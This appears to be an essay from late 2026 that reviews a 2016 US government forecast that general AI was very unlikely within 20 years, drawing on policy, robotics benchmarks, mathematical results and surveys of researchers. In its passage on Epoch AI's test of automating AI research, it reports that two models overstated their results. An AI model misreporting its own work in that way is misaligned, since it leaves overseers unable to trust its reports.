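If making a new law takes several years, a milestone is a useful warning only when it comes several years before the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code.

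According to Sarma and colleagues, AI has passed professional examinations since 2016 and reached the top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years, yet no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of choosing thresholds in advance and agreeing on what a result means. Both problems would have affected the council's milestones.

The argument also does not settle how much to spend. Two governments could fund the same research on keeping AI systems under control, one with a few million dollars and the other with billions, and both could say they were following the council's advice. Somebody who thought superintelligence was a serious danger within 20 years would want the larger programme, and would want it sooner.

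Increasing funding for AI research is good policy if the fears about general AI are unjustified, but it may not be if they are justified. The council wanted more money for AI partly because it would bring faster progress, which would leave less time to solve the safety problems unless safety research sped up as well. Sarma and colleagues disagree, and say that support for AI research should continue whatever the timeline, because research programmes take years to mature and stopping could let competitors get ahead.

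Policy could also overcorrect. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning from the possibility of catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The council was right that policy should not depend on settling the argument about superintelligence. Its claim works well for deciding what to begin in 2016, but less well for deciding how much to spend and how quickly to act.

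### When Congress began to plan for AGI

By 2025 some members of Congress wanted the Pentagon to prepare for AGI specifically. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) records a bill from 31 July that would have required the defense secretary to establish an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that in December House and Senate negotiators agreed to include the idea in the annual defense bill under a broader name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". This committee of senior Pentagon leaders would examine the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

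The provision became law on 18 December 2025 as section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, lists the committee's tasks as forecasting AI's development, assessing adversaries' progress, analysing threats, and planning for advanced systems such as AGI. The legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold add that the committee is to write the Pentagon's policy on evaluating and governing such systems and reducing their risks.

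These duties are close to those in Recommendations 10 and 11, but they are legally binding. The council had advised a subcommittee to monitor AI and left the timing of its reports open. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in the legislation database AGORA, the Pentagon had to establish the new committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee has to meet every quarter. The committee is narrower in one respect, since it belongs to the Pentagon, while the 2016 subcommittee had members from across the government.

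None of this shows that Congress expects AGI soon. A legislator who thought AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving within a decade could have voted for the committee as a precaution. But Congress was no longer willing to leave AGI to research agencies and voluntary monitoring. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, almost ten years before the end of the period in which Holdren and Smith thought human-level machines were very unlikely.

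## How does the judgment look in December 2026?

Just over half of the cover letter's 20 years has passed. The forecast fails if General AI arrives before October 2036. On a strict reading of the council's definition, it hasn't arrived yet, because the best systems of December 2026 still do worse than people at some kinds of thinking. But much of what researchers told the council to watch for has happened. One method now does work that used to need several, models carry knowledge from one language to another, and a single system can handle a wide range of jobs on a computer. There is still no housecleaning robot as capable as a person, which was the council's example.

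### Broader, less structured tasks

Some researchers told officials in 2016 that narrow systems would gradually widen until one of them could do many loosely defined jobs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now do a much wider range of work on computers. As "agents", they can work through a job in many steps using ordinary software. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes OpenAI's videos of its GPT-6 Astra model formatting legal documents, navigating a Texas government website and modelling a car transmission in 3D. OpenAI chose these demonstrations, so they don't show how often the model fails, but no program in 2016 could have done all three jobs.

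Housework is much less advanced. The council wanted a robot "as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning tasks". Companies now sell home robots, but people often control them. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controls 1X's $20,000 NEO humanoid, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) notes that NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but that the robot needs more reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores. The shortfall is therefore partly in the software, which is what matters for General AI.

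ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Tau Robotics, which charges $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said AI could not yet fully control a humanoid, though vacuuming and basic counter-wiping worked fairly well. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, said even picking objects up off the floor was still a challenge for robots.

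*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, examined robots that act without human control. Of the six household tasks it covered, folding laundry and tidying were the closest to real use, and robots had done both in homes they had not seen before. Kitchen cleaning was still unreliable, and no robot had attempted a complete recipe for a dish such as pasta or salad.

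Language models have since become much better at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. The models did far worse at chores: together they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of them put any laundry in the washing machine.

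Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

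Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a weaker result from another set of real robots, with the top language model fully completing one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the top model would complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continued at its pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The faster projection is based on only three months of data, which is weak evidence.

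A robot that succeeds nine times in ten would still fall short of the council's milestone, because cleaning a house takes many steps. If a robot gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 50-step job only about 60 percent of the time.

### One method in place of several

Other researchers expected General AI to come from merging the separate methods that engineers used for different problems, and much of that merger has happened. A language model learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, and similar training works on many kinds of data that engineers can turn into a sequence. Computer code is already text. Engineers can cut a photograph into small squares and convert each one into numbers that the model processes alongside words.

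Robot control took longer. Williams traces it to 2022, when Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps. Separate software still had to move the robot. A year later, Google researchers trained an existing text-and-image model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2, which produced the position and rotation of the robot's gripper as a sequence of numbers. GPT-6 Astra, a general model released in September 2026, can specify the gripper's positions itself, and it briefly outranked specialised robot models on one benchmark.

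Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, performs well in fields that had little in common in 2016. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it ranks first in tests of scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and controlling a robot arm, and second in factual knowledge.

Broad training also tends to beat narrow training. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A model trained broadly and then adapted to each task matched or outperformed single-task models on nearly every task.

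The merger is incomplete. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained separately. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed. *Robot-Use Agents* describes the same delays but treats them as probably solvable.

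### Transfer learning

Transfer learning was the technical problem researchers had named most often. The council imagined a model that, after learning to translate English into Spanish, could much more quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

Google published a modest version of this a month after the council's report. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one model on several pairs of languages, adding only a marker to each sentence to indicate the target language. The model could translate from Portuguese to Spanish, although its training data paired Portuguese with English and English with Spanish, but never Portuguese with Spanish.

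It did so less well than a model trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish examples, scoring 24.8 against 31.5 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. But it then showed the faster learning that the council had described, reaching 31.8 after a little more training on roughly a tenth as many of those examples.

The transfer was limited. A larger model scored 9.1 when translating from Spanish to Japanese, two unrelated languages, without direct training on that pair. This was about half the score Google got by translating through English. The method also worked only for languages already in the model's training data, and it could not give a translation model a different kind of skill, such as writing poetry.

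Chatbots in 2026 can translate Chinese into French and write Russian poetry without separate training for either, so the council's examples no longer distinguish narrow AI from general AI. But these abilities are imperfect evidence of transfer, because the models' training text contains a great deal of Chinese, French and Russian, including poetry.

Robot control is a better test because it is further from text. Across 21 language models, Playground found a correlation of 0.81 between a model's rank in coding and its rank in controlling robots, which suggests that coding skill carries over. But GPT-6.2 Astra is much better with robots than expected from its coding scores. Playground believes the laboratories have started training their models specifically for robots, and any gain from that training comes from practice rather than from skills learned elsewhere.

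Dedicated robot models still depend heavily on demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. He says he "wildly underestimated" what this method could do. Rivière and Denain report that the company Physical Intelligence succeeded on these challenges about 52 percent of the time. They consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck in robotics.

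These developments undercut the argument in footnote 12 that nobody could generalise a narrow solution. Predicting the next word is a narrow problem, yet engineers extended the solution to translation, programming, image recognition and some robot control. The footnote still partly applies to robots, which often need examples of each new task, but it no longer gives a general reason to think General AI is decades away.

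### The full range of cognitive tasks

AI now outperforms almost everyone at some cognitive tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. In October, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

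AI's factual knowledge is also broader than any person's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2, using software tools, scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many fields. When the exam came out in early 2025, the best score was 8 percent.

AI agents still have gaps in their ability to do research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

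Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

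Most adults could not do any of this research, so these failures count against General AI only if "a person" means an expert in the relevant field. Failures at things ordinary people find easy are stronger evidence that it has not arrived. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists failures at counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long jobs. The report dates from February, before the autumn's gains, and some of these weaknesses have probably shrunk. The dishwasher results suggest that some remain, although a dropped plate may reflect poor motor control as much as poor thinking.

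### Has AGI already arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that general AI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they describe general intelligence as competence across many fields, with enough depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, and the four argue that current language models qualify on the same evidence. The mathematical results of the autumn, which came after the article, strengthen their case.

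The best case against them comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following an established theory in psychology, they divide human cognition into ten areas, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 was weakest at storing new long-term memories, where it scored close to zero.

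A person who learns a job one day still knows it the next, but a language model normally needs notes or a record of the earlier work. For this reason, Artificial Analysis let the models in its robot test keep written notes. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the weakness without curing it. The scores they published are out of date, since OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, but better results in mathematics would not by themselves give a model a lasting memory.

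Much of this dispute is about the definition. Both sides accept that the models are excellent at some things and poor at others. Chen and colleagues think a system can be generally intelligent despite serious gaps, as people are, while Hendrycks and colleagues think a system that lacks a basic ability is not generally intelligent. The council's definition, with its phrase "full range", is closer to Hendrycks's, so somebody could accept the argument in *Nature* and still say that the council's General AI has not arrived. The cover letter's "broadly-applicable intelligence" is closer to what Chen and colleagues describe, and on their view Holdren and Smith's forecast has already failed.

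Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Some expect current methods to overcome the remaining gaps, and others expect to need new ideas.

### How the forecasts moved

Researchers' forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved sharply in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and published both sets of results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They kept the strict 2016 definition of HLMI, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column is not from their paper and uses the same straight-line method as the earlier estimates for 2036.

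| Year of survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 22% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 19% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 28% |

The forecast date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. On the intelligence analysts' scale, "very unlikely" would barely have fitted the 2022 forecast, and it no longer fitted the 2023 one, even though HLMI is a harder target than General AI.

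The wording of the question still made a large difference. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When respondents were asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50 percent date was 2116. That was 48 years earlier than in 2022, but the 10 percent date was 2037, almost the same as the 2036 that researchers gave in 2016. On that question, Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" was still a fair summary of expert opinion in 2023.

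The same researchers were too cautious about mathematics. They expected most of the survey's 39 tasks to become possible within ten years but thought solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier–Stokes, would take longer, when it took three years.

The council had doubted that an "intelligence explosion" was even possible, whereas the median respondent saw about an even chance that the argument for one was broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI.

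There has been no survey of researchers of comparable size since the advances of 2026, so the newest estimates come mostly from other methods. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on growth in computing power were in the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait had fallen from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. Some credible forecasters, including the heads of leading AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

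These dates are not directly comparable with the council's, because Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above a human level. A system could do that and still lack some human abilities. A central estimate in the 2030s could also fall before or after October 2036, when Holdren and Smith's 20 years end, so it doesn't show whether the forecasters think AGI will more likely than not arrive within that period.
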